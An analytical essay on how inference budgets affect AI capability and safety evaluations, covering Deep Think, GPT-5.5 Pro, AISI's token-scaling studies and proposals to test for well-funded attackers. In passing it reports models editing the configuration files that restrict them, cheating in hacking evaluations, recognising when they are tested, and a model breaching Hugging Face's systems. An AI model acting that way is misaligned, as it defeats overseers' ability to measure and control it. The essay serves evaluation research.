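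In the other areas, Google DeepMind reports only Deep Think's results, so readers cannot separate the effect of the mode from that of the new weights. Deep Think averaged 1.27 on a set of machine-learning research tasks where a human-written solution scores 1, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded almost every time on three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google DeepMind explained in the 2025 card that such tests often require a model to realise that it can gain further affordances, for example by editing the configuration files that restrict it. Two of the three tests are named "max tokens" and "context size mod". They appear to concern limits on the model's own budget, and if so, the operator may not always be the only one who sets it.

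Mowshowitz still found the card too thin for a frontier model, because Google had summarised its tests in a few lines each.

### Could outsiders build the same mode?

Noam Brown of OpenAI defended Google, a competitor, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes at length. Brown argued that intelligence is now a function of inference compute, and that most safety policies date from around 2023, before extra inference compute made much difference. He said that anyone willing to write the software could already run a released model with more compute than Deep Think uses and get far better results. He wants developers to measure their ordinary models at large compute budgets. If they had done so, he argued, releasing Deep Think would hardly have affected safety and would only have made a good set-up easier for casual users to get.

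The argument doesn't fit the upgrade that prompted it, because Brown, like Mowshowitz at the time, discussed Deep Think as if only the compute had changed. On the old weights, the first Gemini 3 Deep Think cost about 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro and raised the ARC-AGI-2 score from 31.1% to 45.1%, according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. That is 7 points for each tenfold increase in spending. At that rate, reaching the upgrade's 84.6% would have taken roughly 400,000 times the budget of the first Deep Think. Two data points are a poor basis for a forecast, and the curve could have steepened, but an outsider with access to Gemini 3 Pro was very unlikely to match the upgrade by sending more queries.

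Brown's argument is stronger for a mode that actually runs on released weights, such as GPT-5.5 Pro, but outsiders still can't easily copy that mode. OpenAI doesn't give customers the model's full reasoning, so an outsider who runs the ordinary model eight times gets only eight answers and, on request, a summary of the reasoning behind each. The outsider can partly reproduce Pro by having another model pick the best answer. OpenAI can use everything the model wrote to choose an answer, and can train or tune its selection method on that text.

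Iyengar's formula for imperfect verifiers shows how much the selection method can matter. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 20% of attempts and makes eight attempts. At least one is right 83% of the time. If the outsider's method accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the final answer is right 39% of the time. If the developer's method accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the final answer is right 71% of the time, with the same weights and number of attempts.

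This advantage disappears when the task itself shows whether an answer works, as hacking does, so a home-made version should be nearly as good as the developer's there. Both companies' results fit this. Deep Think added nothing to Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking, and GPT-5.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5.5 on CVE-Bench. Choosing well between answers matters much more in biology, where they are slow to check, and Pro clearly beat the ordinary model on OpenAI's two biology tests. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that an ordinary model's results are a reasonable proxy for those of its Pro or Deep Think mode in hacking, if testers allow many attempts, and a poorer one in biology.

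Mowshowitz argues that if the developer's set-up is no better than what others could build, developers should have tested the ordinary model with a similar set-up before its release, and should do the same for Claude and ChatGPT. If it is appreciably better, it needs its own tests. Either way, somebody has to run the model at a high budget, and using the "same underlying model" only affects when that test should happen.

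He also argues that much of the difficulty of using a large budget is working out how to spend it well. A ready-made mode removes that difficulty. Someone with $1,000 and no expertise can get what previously took $1,000 and a skilled programmer, even if the best result available to an expert hasn't changed. Brown concedes the point about casual users but treats it as minor. It may be more important for safety, because many of the people safeguards are meant to stop are casual users.

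### What scores leave out

A built-in mode can also make an attack harder to notice. OpenAI says it scores CVE-Bench on single attempts partly because defenders look for large numbers of attempts, so a model that succeeds the first time may escape detection. A mode that considers 16 approaches internally and carries out only the best one leaves one set of traces on a live system, rather than the 16 sets left by someone who tries each attack. Best-of-n tests of the ordinary model don't capture this difference, because they count a success on the sixteenth attempt the same as a success on the first.

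OpenAI also calls its safety results in general "strong proxies", including how often the model refuses harmful requests. Parallel attempts could change the refusal rate too. If a model wrongly complies with a request in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, there is a 7.7% chance that at least one of eight will comply. Whether the user sees that answer depends on how the final answer is chosen. A method that favours the most helpful answer would tend to pick it, while one that checks for violations would discard it.

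The little published evidence on this is reassuring. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro's content-safety results were similar with and without Deep Think. In the company's automated tests, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think broke Google's content rules less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but refused harmless requests more often. OpenAI has published no such comparison for GPT-5.5 Pro.

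## The UK AI Security Institute's tests at large token budgets

OpenAI and Google decided how much to test their own high-compute modes, and they published few comparisons between budgets. AISI tests models from several developers and sets its own limits. In 2026 it published two studies that gave models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow and recorded how scores changed as token use increased. Both also compared older and newer models in the same set-up, which helps indicate how much of a gain comes from the model rather than the larger budget.

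### Hacking exercises at 50 million tokens

For the first study, in March 2026, AISI worked with Irregular, an AI security company. Each tested models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private set of hacking exercises. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps). Success rates rose with the budget for all the models, but rose more for the newer ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

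According to AISI, larger token budgets rarely changed results before November 2025. Models lost track of what they had done, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long runs, so their performance soon plateaued. The newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens.

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. An operator could instead split the 50 million tokens into 25 short runs. If every task had a 5% chance of success in each run, 25 runs would solve 72% of them, compared with the 30% that the single long run might reach. But a model that averages 5% usually has many tasks it almost never solves in a short run, and some of the late successes in AISI's data may be on such tasks.

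Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a test budget. That point is a good guide to what an economical user would spend, but it is a poor place for a safety test to stop, because an attacker who needs only one success against one target may pay well beyond it.

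### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The March study covered only hacking. In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted every task ten times. In five attempts it learned after each submission whether the answer was right, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. The study also reused AISI's results from two hacking benchmarks, where models always received feedback. Ten models had attempted 71 short exercises with up to 50 million tokens, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million.

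For the five main benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the score at the largest usual budget with the score at their own limit. The last column converts each gain to a common scale:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
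| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic programming tasks, had the same average gain, but HealthBench's budget was about 625 times its usual size and SWE-Bench Pro's was less than twice. Models also differed widely, and on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam the spread between them was about as wide as the average gain. The FrontierMath result is the less reliable of the two because the study used only 12 of its problems, so each is worth more than eight points.

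These figures seem to conflict with AISI's July briefing, which says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved software scores by about 25%. The results differ mainly because the comparisons start at different budgets. Published tests allow the equivalent of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens on TerminalBench and 0.5 to 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues measured from the top of each range, while AISI started near the bottom. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two comparisons don't overlap, since AISI's ends at 10 million tokens and the other begins at 16 million.

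The 25% also seems to be a proportional rise. AISI gives 22% for mathematics and academic questions, where McFadyen and colleagues found gains of less than 12 points. On FrontierMath, a single run averaged 62.5% at 10 million tokens, up 11.7 points, which is a proportional rise of about 23%. If the 25% for software is also proportional, it represents about 13 points, almost all gained within budgets that some evaluators already use.

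It is hard to say what a usual budget is because few evaluators report their limits. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources for these benchmarks and found no token limit reported in 42 and no cost limit in 57. Without these limits, readers can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or the budget.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A higher score at a large budget can come from three kinds of improvement, which McFadyen and colleagues measured separately:

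- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. The second success rules out most lucky ones.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve a task within reach.

Their estimates compare the oldest and newest models on tasks of average difficulty:

| Benchmark | Change in reach (points) | Change in reliability (points) | Tokens needed by the newest model, relative to the oldest |
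|---|---|---|---|
| Short hacking exercises | +49 | +22 | 25% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | 67% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | 51% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | 81% |

Reach improved on every benchmark. On the hacking exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, it improved most on the harder tasks. Efficiency is harder to compare because newer models also solve harder tasks, which may need more tokens. On the 27 hacking exercises that every model could solve, McFadyen and colleagues found that the newest model used about 40% as many tokens as the oldest, compared with 25% in the table.

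Better efficiency only shifts a capability curve to the left, while better reach and reliability raise it. Ord regarded raising the curve as the better sign of progress. These results suggest that reach and reliability have improved more than efficiency. They also suggest that extra tokens can't fully substitute for a newer model, since there were some tasks the older models couldn't solve at any budget tested.

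### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that used the whole budget with ten runs that used a tenth each, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. The scores below are for each benchmark's largest budget, and the last column gives the total budget at which ten short runs began to win:

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Ten runs win from |
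|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 tokens |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million tokens |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million tokens |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million tokens |

On the last three, where the model works in a persistent computer environment, splitting the budget helps only when each part is large. The newest models gained least from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

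The comparison assumes a perfect verifier. This matters most on HealthBench, where another language model grades the answers and users would not have access to its grades. Compared with two stronger models, the grader overrated 17% of answers by more than 0.2 on a scale that runs up to 1. Keeping the best of ten answers favours the overrated ones. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out on average, since the grader underrated answers about as often, but that does not remove this bias. If the errors were independent, there would be an 84% chance that at least one of ten answers was overrated by more than 0.2. The errors tended to fall on the same questions, which reduces the problem, but part of the 28-point gain is probably due to luck in grading. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader almost never accepted a wrong answer, so that gain is more trustworthy.

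### Who determines the shape of the curve?

The finding that newer models gain more from the same extra tokens suggests that a model's weights determine how its capability changes with the token budget, and that the deployer only chooses the budget.

The hacking results support this best. McFadyen and colleagues measured how steeply each model's curve rose once it had begun to solve tasks, and compared that slope with the model's release date. The rank correlation was 0.94 on the short hacking exercises and 0.60 on FrontierMath and TerminalBench. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. All the models on a benchmark had much the same set-up, so the differences in slope must come largely from the models.

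On the other three benchmarks, the correlation was weak or absent: 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, 0.07 on Humanity's Last Exam and −0.07 on HealthBench. Some curves were flat. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest model plateaued, the oldest because it could complete only a few steps and the newest because it had already completed most of them. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined.

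A curve can also flatten because of how the runs end. On every main benchmark except TerminalBench, at least 92% of runs without feedback stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer, and only a few ran out of tokens. A higher limit would have added little to the repeating runs, because the model had stopped producing new answers, at least under the prompt it received. On TerminalBench, where every curve was still rising, 34.5% of runs without feedback ran out of tokens.

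*More compute, more capability* also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set. AISI has not yet published the details, and some of these reversals may be due to chance. If two models each had a 50% chance on a task and a tester ran both five times, the newer one would score lower about 38% of the time. If the reversals are real, a model's curve for a whole benchmark is weak evidence of its curve for any one task, and the single-task curve matters more when that task is dangerous.

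The deployer also affects the shape of the curve. On Humanity's Last Exam, five of the six models levelled off without feedback, but with feedback Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were both still improving at the token limit. Feedback comes from outside the model, as does the scaffold, the software that runs the model in a loop, gives it tools and shortens its record. AISI says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's share of the gains from the model's. The one direct comparison suggests the scaffold's effect is small, though it covers only one model and one set of tasks. The 2026 forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems do long tasks, found no significant difference when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 with Anthropic's own programming scaffold.

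AISI takes its scores at small budgets from runs that were given a large one. METR (2026) points out that this matches separate runs at each budget only if the model's behaviour doesn't depend on how many tokens it expects to have left. A person works differently with a day for a job than with a week, and a model might too if it knew its budget. In an exchange with Ord about similar curves from METR, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that cutting runs short probably makes models look much worse at small budgets than they could be, and Ord agreed. If so, AISI's curves are too low at small budgets and overstate the gain from extra tokens.

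Long runs may also eventually lose their advantage over repeated independent attempts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compared results using Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one of winning. Making repeated independent attempts gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the larger set of attempts has ten-to-one odds of containing the best one. All four systems kept improving, but by the largest budgets their combined results were gaining less than 400 points per tenfold increase. An operator might then do as well by starting new attempts, and the result depends less on the model's ability to use a long run.

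The division therefore holds only within one set-up. The weights strongly affect how a model responds to more tokens, but a deployer can change that response by adding a verifier or dividing the budget differently.

### A time horizon of two hours or fourteen

AISI summarises its hacking results as an 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. It assigns each exercise a length based on the time it takes a human, then finds the horizon by fitting a curve of success rate against length. To calculate the horizon for a smaller budget, it counts any success that used more tokens than that budget as a failure.

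At the current frontier, the estimated time horizon is about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours at 50 million, so twenty times the tokens gives a horizon seven times as long. The horizon of the recent model in AISI's other example rose sixfold, from 40 minutes to four hours.

The 14-hour estimate is uncertain. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the length of its longest exercise as 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the estimate lies beyond anything it tested. Only six exercises took eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model rarely fails on the longest tasks, the results give little evidence of where it would begin to fail, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitting method.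 The exercise lengths are also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

AISI had kept the 2.5-million-token limit so that it could compare models over time. It wrote that without the limit, success rates were so high that horizons became "impossible to calculate". Two months later, it published horizons at 50 million tokens. These horizons are better as evidence that the smaller limit greatly understates the models' abilities than as measurements of how long a task the models can complete.

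The budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. For models released in the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. At the midpoints of these ranges, the horizon would grow about 280-fold in a year at the larger budget and about 25-fold at the smaller. Such growth rates rarely last, and the steeper one depends on the estimates closest to the limit of the test. But evaluators who track progress at a fixed small budget will probably underestimate it, because a small budget reduces the newest models' measured performance the most.

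A large token budget also gives a model more time to find unintended ways to pass a test. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking capability. Some successes late in a run may therefore come from shortcuts in the test environment rather than the skill the test was meant to measure.

### How many tokens does an hour of human work take?

A fixed budget cuts off long tasks first, because they need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens with which any model had solved a task with the time the task takes a skilled person, using 211 software tasks from METR and 78 hacking exercises of its own. It describes the relationship as a power law,

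tokens = k × (human time)^α,

where k is a constant and α is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. With an exponent of 1, a task twice as long needs twice as many tokens. With 0.7, it needs only about 1.6 times as many.

In the same note, AISI says that a one-minute task costs thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. These examples don't fit the exponent. Starting from 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task and counting a week as 40 working hours, the formula gives:

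| Human time | AISI's examples | α = 0.7 | α = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | thousands | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 hour | millions | 88,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 week | billions | 1.2 million | 12 million |

An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so a thousandfold increase in tokens implies an exponent of about 1.7. Going from an hour to a working week implies about 1.9. Even the most generous reading, from 10,000 tokens for a minute to one million for an hour, gives 1.1.

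One possible explanation is that AISI fitted the relationship the other way round, with human time as the outcome. Exponents of 0.7 to 1.0 would then become 1.0 to 1.4 for tokens as a function of human time, which is closer to the examples. Alternatively, the examples may describe typical runs, while the fit was based on the successful runs that used the fewest tokens. AISI has not yet published the full analysis, so both explanations are guesses.

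The Institute's other results favour an exponent of 1 or more. The Last Ones takes an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per hour of human work. That is consistent with "millions" of tokens for a one-hour task and an exponent near 1. The time horizon was seven times as long with twenty times the tokens, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5, though the time horizon measures reliable success by frontier models, not the fewest tokens any model needs to succeed.

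At 1.5 million tokens per hour and an exponent of 1, a week-long task needs about 60 million tokens, which AISI already allows in some tests. If such a task needs billions instead, almost every existing test of a dangerous week-long task would end before the model had a fair chance to finish.

### Larger tasks or more spending per task

Longer tasks may simply need more tokens, so it helps here to use Redwood Research's distinction between doing larger tasks and using more compute on the same task, which mattered little for the ARC-AGI puzzles. Dividing each token limit by the time horizon at that limit gives 1.25 million tokens per hour of human work at the smaller limit and about 3.6 million at the larger. The twentyfold increase in the limit therefore combines a sevenfold increase in task length with a roughly threefold increase in tokens per hour of work.

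The average run at the 50-million-token limit cost AISI $10, which is still far less than an expert would charge for several hours' work.

Ord doubted how well the distinction works in practice. He noted that the most economical budget for new models had been rising, both in dollars and in dollars per hour of human work. So even if newer models were only taking on larger tasks, they would be getting more expensive relative to the people they replace. He also noted that the cost curves of several OpenAI models cross, so each is cheaper at some task lengths and more expensive at others. MIRI found, by contrast, that models trained with more compute scored higher at any inference budget. As Greenblatt argued, the crossings may partly reflect how METR cut runs short.

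MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, tests much larger tasks. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes 25 existing programs that a model has to rebuild without seeing the source code or using the internet. The rebuilt program must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the model never sees. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which also funded it (Rein 2026, *MirrorCode*). Many programming benchmarks limit spending to about $1–10 per task, while each attempt on MirrorCode's public leaderboard may use up to 10 billion tokens and seven days.

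Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, and the engineer's pay for that time would probably be well above $251. The usual $10 limit would have stopped the run after about 4% of its spending, and the tester would probably have recorded a failure. The extra spending went to a larger job. One of the largest tasks, which Epoch AI ran without the seven-day limit, took 19 days and $2,600 for a single attempt.

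MirrorCode also has limits as evidence about ordinary work. The programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did, but it can't rule out some effect. Models can also check their work on these tasks by comparing outputs, and AISI expects extra compute to help most when such checking is possible. In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a reply from METR's side calls MirrorCode's tasks less representative than those in METR's main set, and adds that models had partly saturated the benchmark while its makers were still building it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best model's solve rate at 56% in June, so it still often failed on large programs.

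For its main measure of time horizons, METR instead gives each model enough tokens for its performance to plateau, then reports the length of task it completes half the time. METR acknowledges that this score isn't well defined if performance never levels off. Its alternative for such tasks is the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which a model still does at least as well as a person who spends the same amount. AI systems tend to do better than people at small budgets and worse at large ones, so their curves of performance against budget usually cross. The measure uses the whole curve and doesn't assume a plateau. It fails when the model is better at every budget, and it becomes unstable when the two curves rise at similar rates.

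Repeated runs are expensive on MirrorCode, whose leaderboard has 30 tasks with three attempts each. Testing one model would cost about $23,000 if all 90 attempts cost as much as the gotree run, and $234,000 if they cost as much as the 19-day run. AISI is working on ways to forecast high-budget scores from cheaper runs, but it still lists whether this can work as an open question.

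## The proposal to test for a $10 million attacker

AISI paid about $10 for an average hacking run with a limit of 50 million tokens. A government could spend a million times as much on a target it cared about. Brown calls safety evaluations "broken" because of this gap. In his lecture slides, he puts the usual test budget below $100 and says that "a dedicated state actor can easily spend $10M on inference", which is more than 100,000 times as much.

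### What Brown and Cerruti propose

Brown wants developers to estimate what a model would do with a $10 million budget without spending that much on every test. They would measure the model at several budgets they can afford and project from the capability curve to budgets they can't. These projections need a stated margin of error, since nobody has run the model at the larger budgets. At ICML, Brown also proposed updating developers' preparedness frameworks, the policies that tie dangerous skills to required safeguards, to account for "realistic high-compute use".

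He also sees large budgets as a preview of later models, because a capability that costs $1 million today might cost $100 next year. The price of an 88% score on ARC-AGI-1 did fall almost that fast, but at Epoch AI's general estimate of a five- to tenfold fall each year, a 10,000-fold fall would take four to six years. Brown admits that some behaviour will be hard to preview, because the only way to know for sure what a model will do by the end of a month-long task is to run it for a month.

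Tommaso Cerruti makes a related argument in *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*. He considers an adaptive attacker who writes many variants of a prompt, uses other models to improve them, and moves compute towards whatever works. He still finds fixed safety checks useful, but wants developers to state the conditions under which each safety claim holds, including the attacker's budget.

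He also argues that the possible payoff can justify heavy spending. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns V, it is profitable on average whenever p × V is greater than c. With $10 runs and a ransom of $1 million, an attack breaks even at a success rate of one in 100,000. A tester who made 100 runs would almost certainly see no success at that rate.

Brown's attacker spends money on solving the task, while Cerruti's also spends it on getting past the model's refusals. A developer can measure the two separately by testing capability on a version of the model that doesn't refuse and safeguards on the version it sells. Each result needs its own budget, because safeguards that withstand 100 attempts may fail within 10,000.

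### What the safety frameworks assume

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already calls for much of what Brown wants. Tests should show roughly the most that the attacker OpenAI has in mind could get the model to do. Testers should use the highest-capability settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because scaffolds and elicitation keep improving.

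But OpenAI doesn't specify how much this attacker can spend. Its sections on measuring capabilities give no figure in tokens, attempts or dollars. OpenAI describes attackers by their skill. The High threshold in biology concerns novices with basic technical training, and the harm is terrorism by non-state groups. The Critical threshold concerns help that lets an expert create a new kind of threat. A strict reading of "highest-capability" settings would also require testing Pro every time, which OpenAI doesn't do.

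OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, also treats tests as lower bounds and adds "safety margins". For example, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds have a similar purpose. A margin can replace a projection, but only over a short distance. If a score rises by m points per tenfold increase in budget, covering an attacker with R times the tester's budget takes a margin of

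m × log₁₀(R) points.

In AISI's example from March 2026, a model's success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, or about 18 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. At that rate, a margin of 18 points would cover an attacker with ten times the tester's budget. Covering the gap between a $100 test and a $10 million attacker would take a margin of 90 points, so almost any model would count as dangerous.

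Google DeepMind does set limits within individual tests. It allowed Gemini 2.5 Deep Think 50 attempts at each hacking challenge, which would cost about $500 at AISI's average price per run. This is effectively an inference budget, and almost any attacker could afford it.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is built around Risk Reports, with provisions for publication and outside review. An attacker's budget would fit in these reports, where reviewers could question it. The budget could also go in the policy itself, because Anthropic revises the policy often and the same sum of money buys more compute each year. Anthropic lists four versions that took effect between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July.

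#### OpenAI's revision

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its framework. One of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that another, Astra, might be Critical in hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the change as a rewrite. OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), covers monitoring, alignment and the isolation of research computers. It mentions inference compute only in estimating that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute being monitored, and gives no guidance on how much compute a capability test should use.

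On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework. It said that "with the right tools and access" the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tools and access are affordances in Apollo's sense. Compute is missing from that description, although finding such a flaw for $50 would mean something very different from finding it for $5 million.

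In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. These reviews would be a natural place to ask what a model could do with a much larger budget.

### Projecting from $10 to $10 million

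AISI's example shows how hard the projection is. If the cost of a run is C dollars and an average run at 50 million tokens costs $10, the straight line through AISI's two points is

score = 30 + 17.9 × log₁₀(C/10).

At $10 million, the line gives 137%. It passes 100% at about $82,000, so the real curve must bend before then, but many curves pass through the two measured points, so they don't determine where. The table compares the straight line with two invented S-shaped curves, one that rises towards 100% and one that levels off at 40%. It assumes that cost is proportional to tokens.

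| Cost of a run | Straight line | S-curve towards 100% | S-curve towards 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| $10 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| $100 | 48% | 66% | 39% |
| $1,000 | 66% | 90% | 40% |
| $10 million | 137% | 100% | 40% |

At $10 million, the two S-curves differ by 60 points, and one model is far more dangerous than the other. A $100 test would already separate them by 27 points. Each increase in the test budget is therefore valuable, even if the budget stays far below $10 million. But a curve that looks flat at $1,000 could still rise at higher budgets, for instance if some tasks need a very long search before the model makes progress.

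Random error also grows as the projection moves further from the tested budgets. Suppose testers made 100 separate runs at each of the two budgets. Even if the true curve were straight, random error alone would give the projection a 95% margin of about 16 points either way at $100 and about 51 points at $10 million.

On the most worrying tasks, the model may never succeed at a small budget, which leaves testers no successes from which to project its success rate at a larger one. After N failures in a row, a tester can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 3/N. If the success rate were one in a million, an attacker who spent $10 million on a million $10 runs would have a 63% chance of at least one success. To rule out a rate that high by brute force, the tester would need about three million failures in a row, which would cost $30 million, three times the attacker's budget.

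A $10 million budget also can't be spent in one run. Claude Opus 4.7 spent about $18 an hour when it rebuilt the gotree program for Epoch AI. At that rate, a single run would take 64 years to spend $10 million, and an attacker who wanted a result within a month would need about 760 runs at once. The projection therefore has to cover parallel compute, but AISI's data points come from single runs. Brown expects future agents to share knowledge and specialise, as people do, and such agents might achieve more with the money than separate runs would.

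### Evidence from open mathematical problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, provides rare evidence of what happens when the budget for a very hard task grows. It contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Because no one has solved them, testers can't know in advance which ones a model can solve, and they face the same uncertainty about attacks on well-defended systems.

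GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems within a limit of $300 or 72 hours each. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000 in total, it reportedly solved five. A tester who stopped at that limit would have missed three of the five, which supports Brown's case for testing at larger budgets.

A slope taken from elsewhere can also give badly wrong predictions. If the limited test made one attempt at each problem, it cost at most $20,400. In that case, spending about 11 times as much raised the share of problems solved from 2.9% to 7.4%, or roughly four points per tenfold increase in spending. AISI's slope of 18 points would have predicted 14 or 15 solved problems instead of five. On the same assumption, the first two solutions cost at most about $10,000 each and the other three at least $66,000 each.

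If the solve rate rises four percentage points with each tenfold increase in budget, a model given $10 million per problem would solve about 15 of the 68. That number is unreliable as a forecast because it rests on five successes and a straight line extended across more than three orders of magnitude. Checking it would cost up to $680 million.

### The cost of testing at larger budgets

Outside testers already struggle with much smaller budgets. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger tests use so much compute that building good security benchmarks is becoming prohibitively expensive. Testers often share a single capped connection to the model, and some get only days to test before release instead of weeks. One of Epoch AI's MirrorCode runs took 19 days, so those testers couldn't finish such a run even if they had the money.

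A developer could afford a limited version of Brown's proposal, though. Suppose it chose 20 dangerous tasks and ran each five times at $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. This would cost at most about $1.1 million, nearly all of it for the $10,000 runs. OpenAI already accepts an overhead of roughly 20% for monitoring its most capable models, so whether to spend this much is mainly a question of priorities. The largest budget tested would still be a thousandth of $10 million, but the developer could project from results at $10,000 instead of $10.

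Cheating by models also adds to the cost, because testers have to closely inspect successes at large budgets. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models increasingly cheat in tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

### Choosing the attacker

Brown's $10 million is a plausible sum for a state, but states could spend more and most other attackers would spend far less. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but might not match a state with specialist staff. It adds that a state's abilities are hard to estimate because the information is classified. Evaluators testing for a state attacker therefore have to guess both its budget and how well it would use it.

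Small sums can also matter. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, from the technology policy centre Princeton CITP, reports that an attacker with about $36 of computing time, enough for eight hours on an H100 AI chip, could improve an agent's success rate on a hacking benchmark by over 40% with fairly simple methods. At the same price, $10 million would pay for about 250 such chips running for a year. Princeton CITP also notes that ransomware brings in more than $1 billion a year, so criminals can have the money and the motive to buy compute.

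How the attacker gets access matters as much as the budget. An attacker who buys $10 million of compute through the developer's own service is a very large customer, whom the developer can monitor for misuse and cut off, so the budget is partly an affordance that the developer controls. Someone who has stolen the weights can run them on other computers, out of the developer's sight. Brown argues that weights become relatively less important as inference matters more, because a thief also needs the computing capacity to run them, but he still thinks securing them "matters enormously". The 2024 paper cites experts who believe determined states could already steal them.

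A developer could publish the curve and mark on it the budgets of an amateur, a criminal group and a state, as Cerruti's labels would allow, instead of settling on one attacker. The safeguards might then differ by attacker, with filters aimed at amateurs and protection of the weights aimed at states.

### Thresholds that every model would cross

If developers tested all thresholds at $10 million, many older models might cross them too, since even a tiny success rate can be enough at that budget. OpenAI treats a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out, which would make the problem worse because it could rule out very few models. A classification that covers nearly every model doesn't help a developer decide which ones need stronger safeguards.

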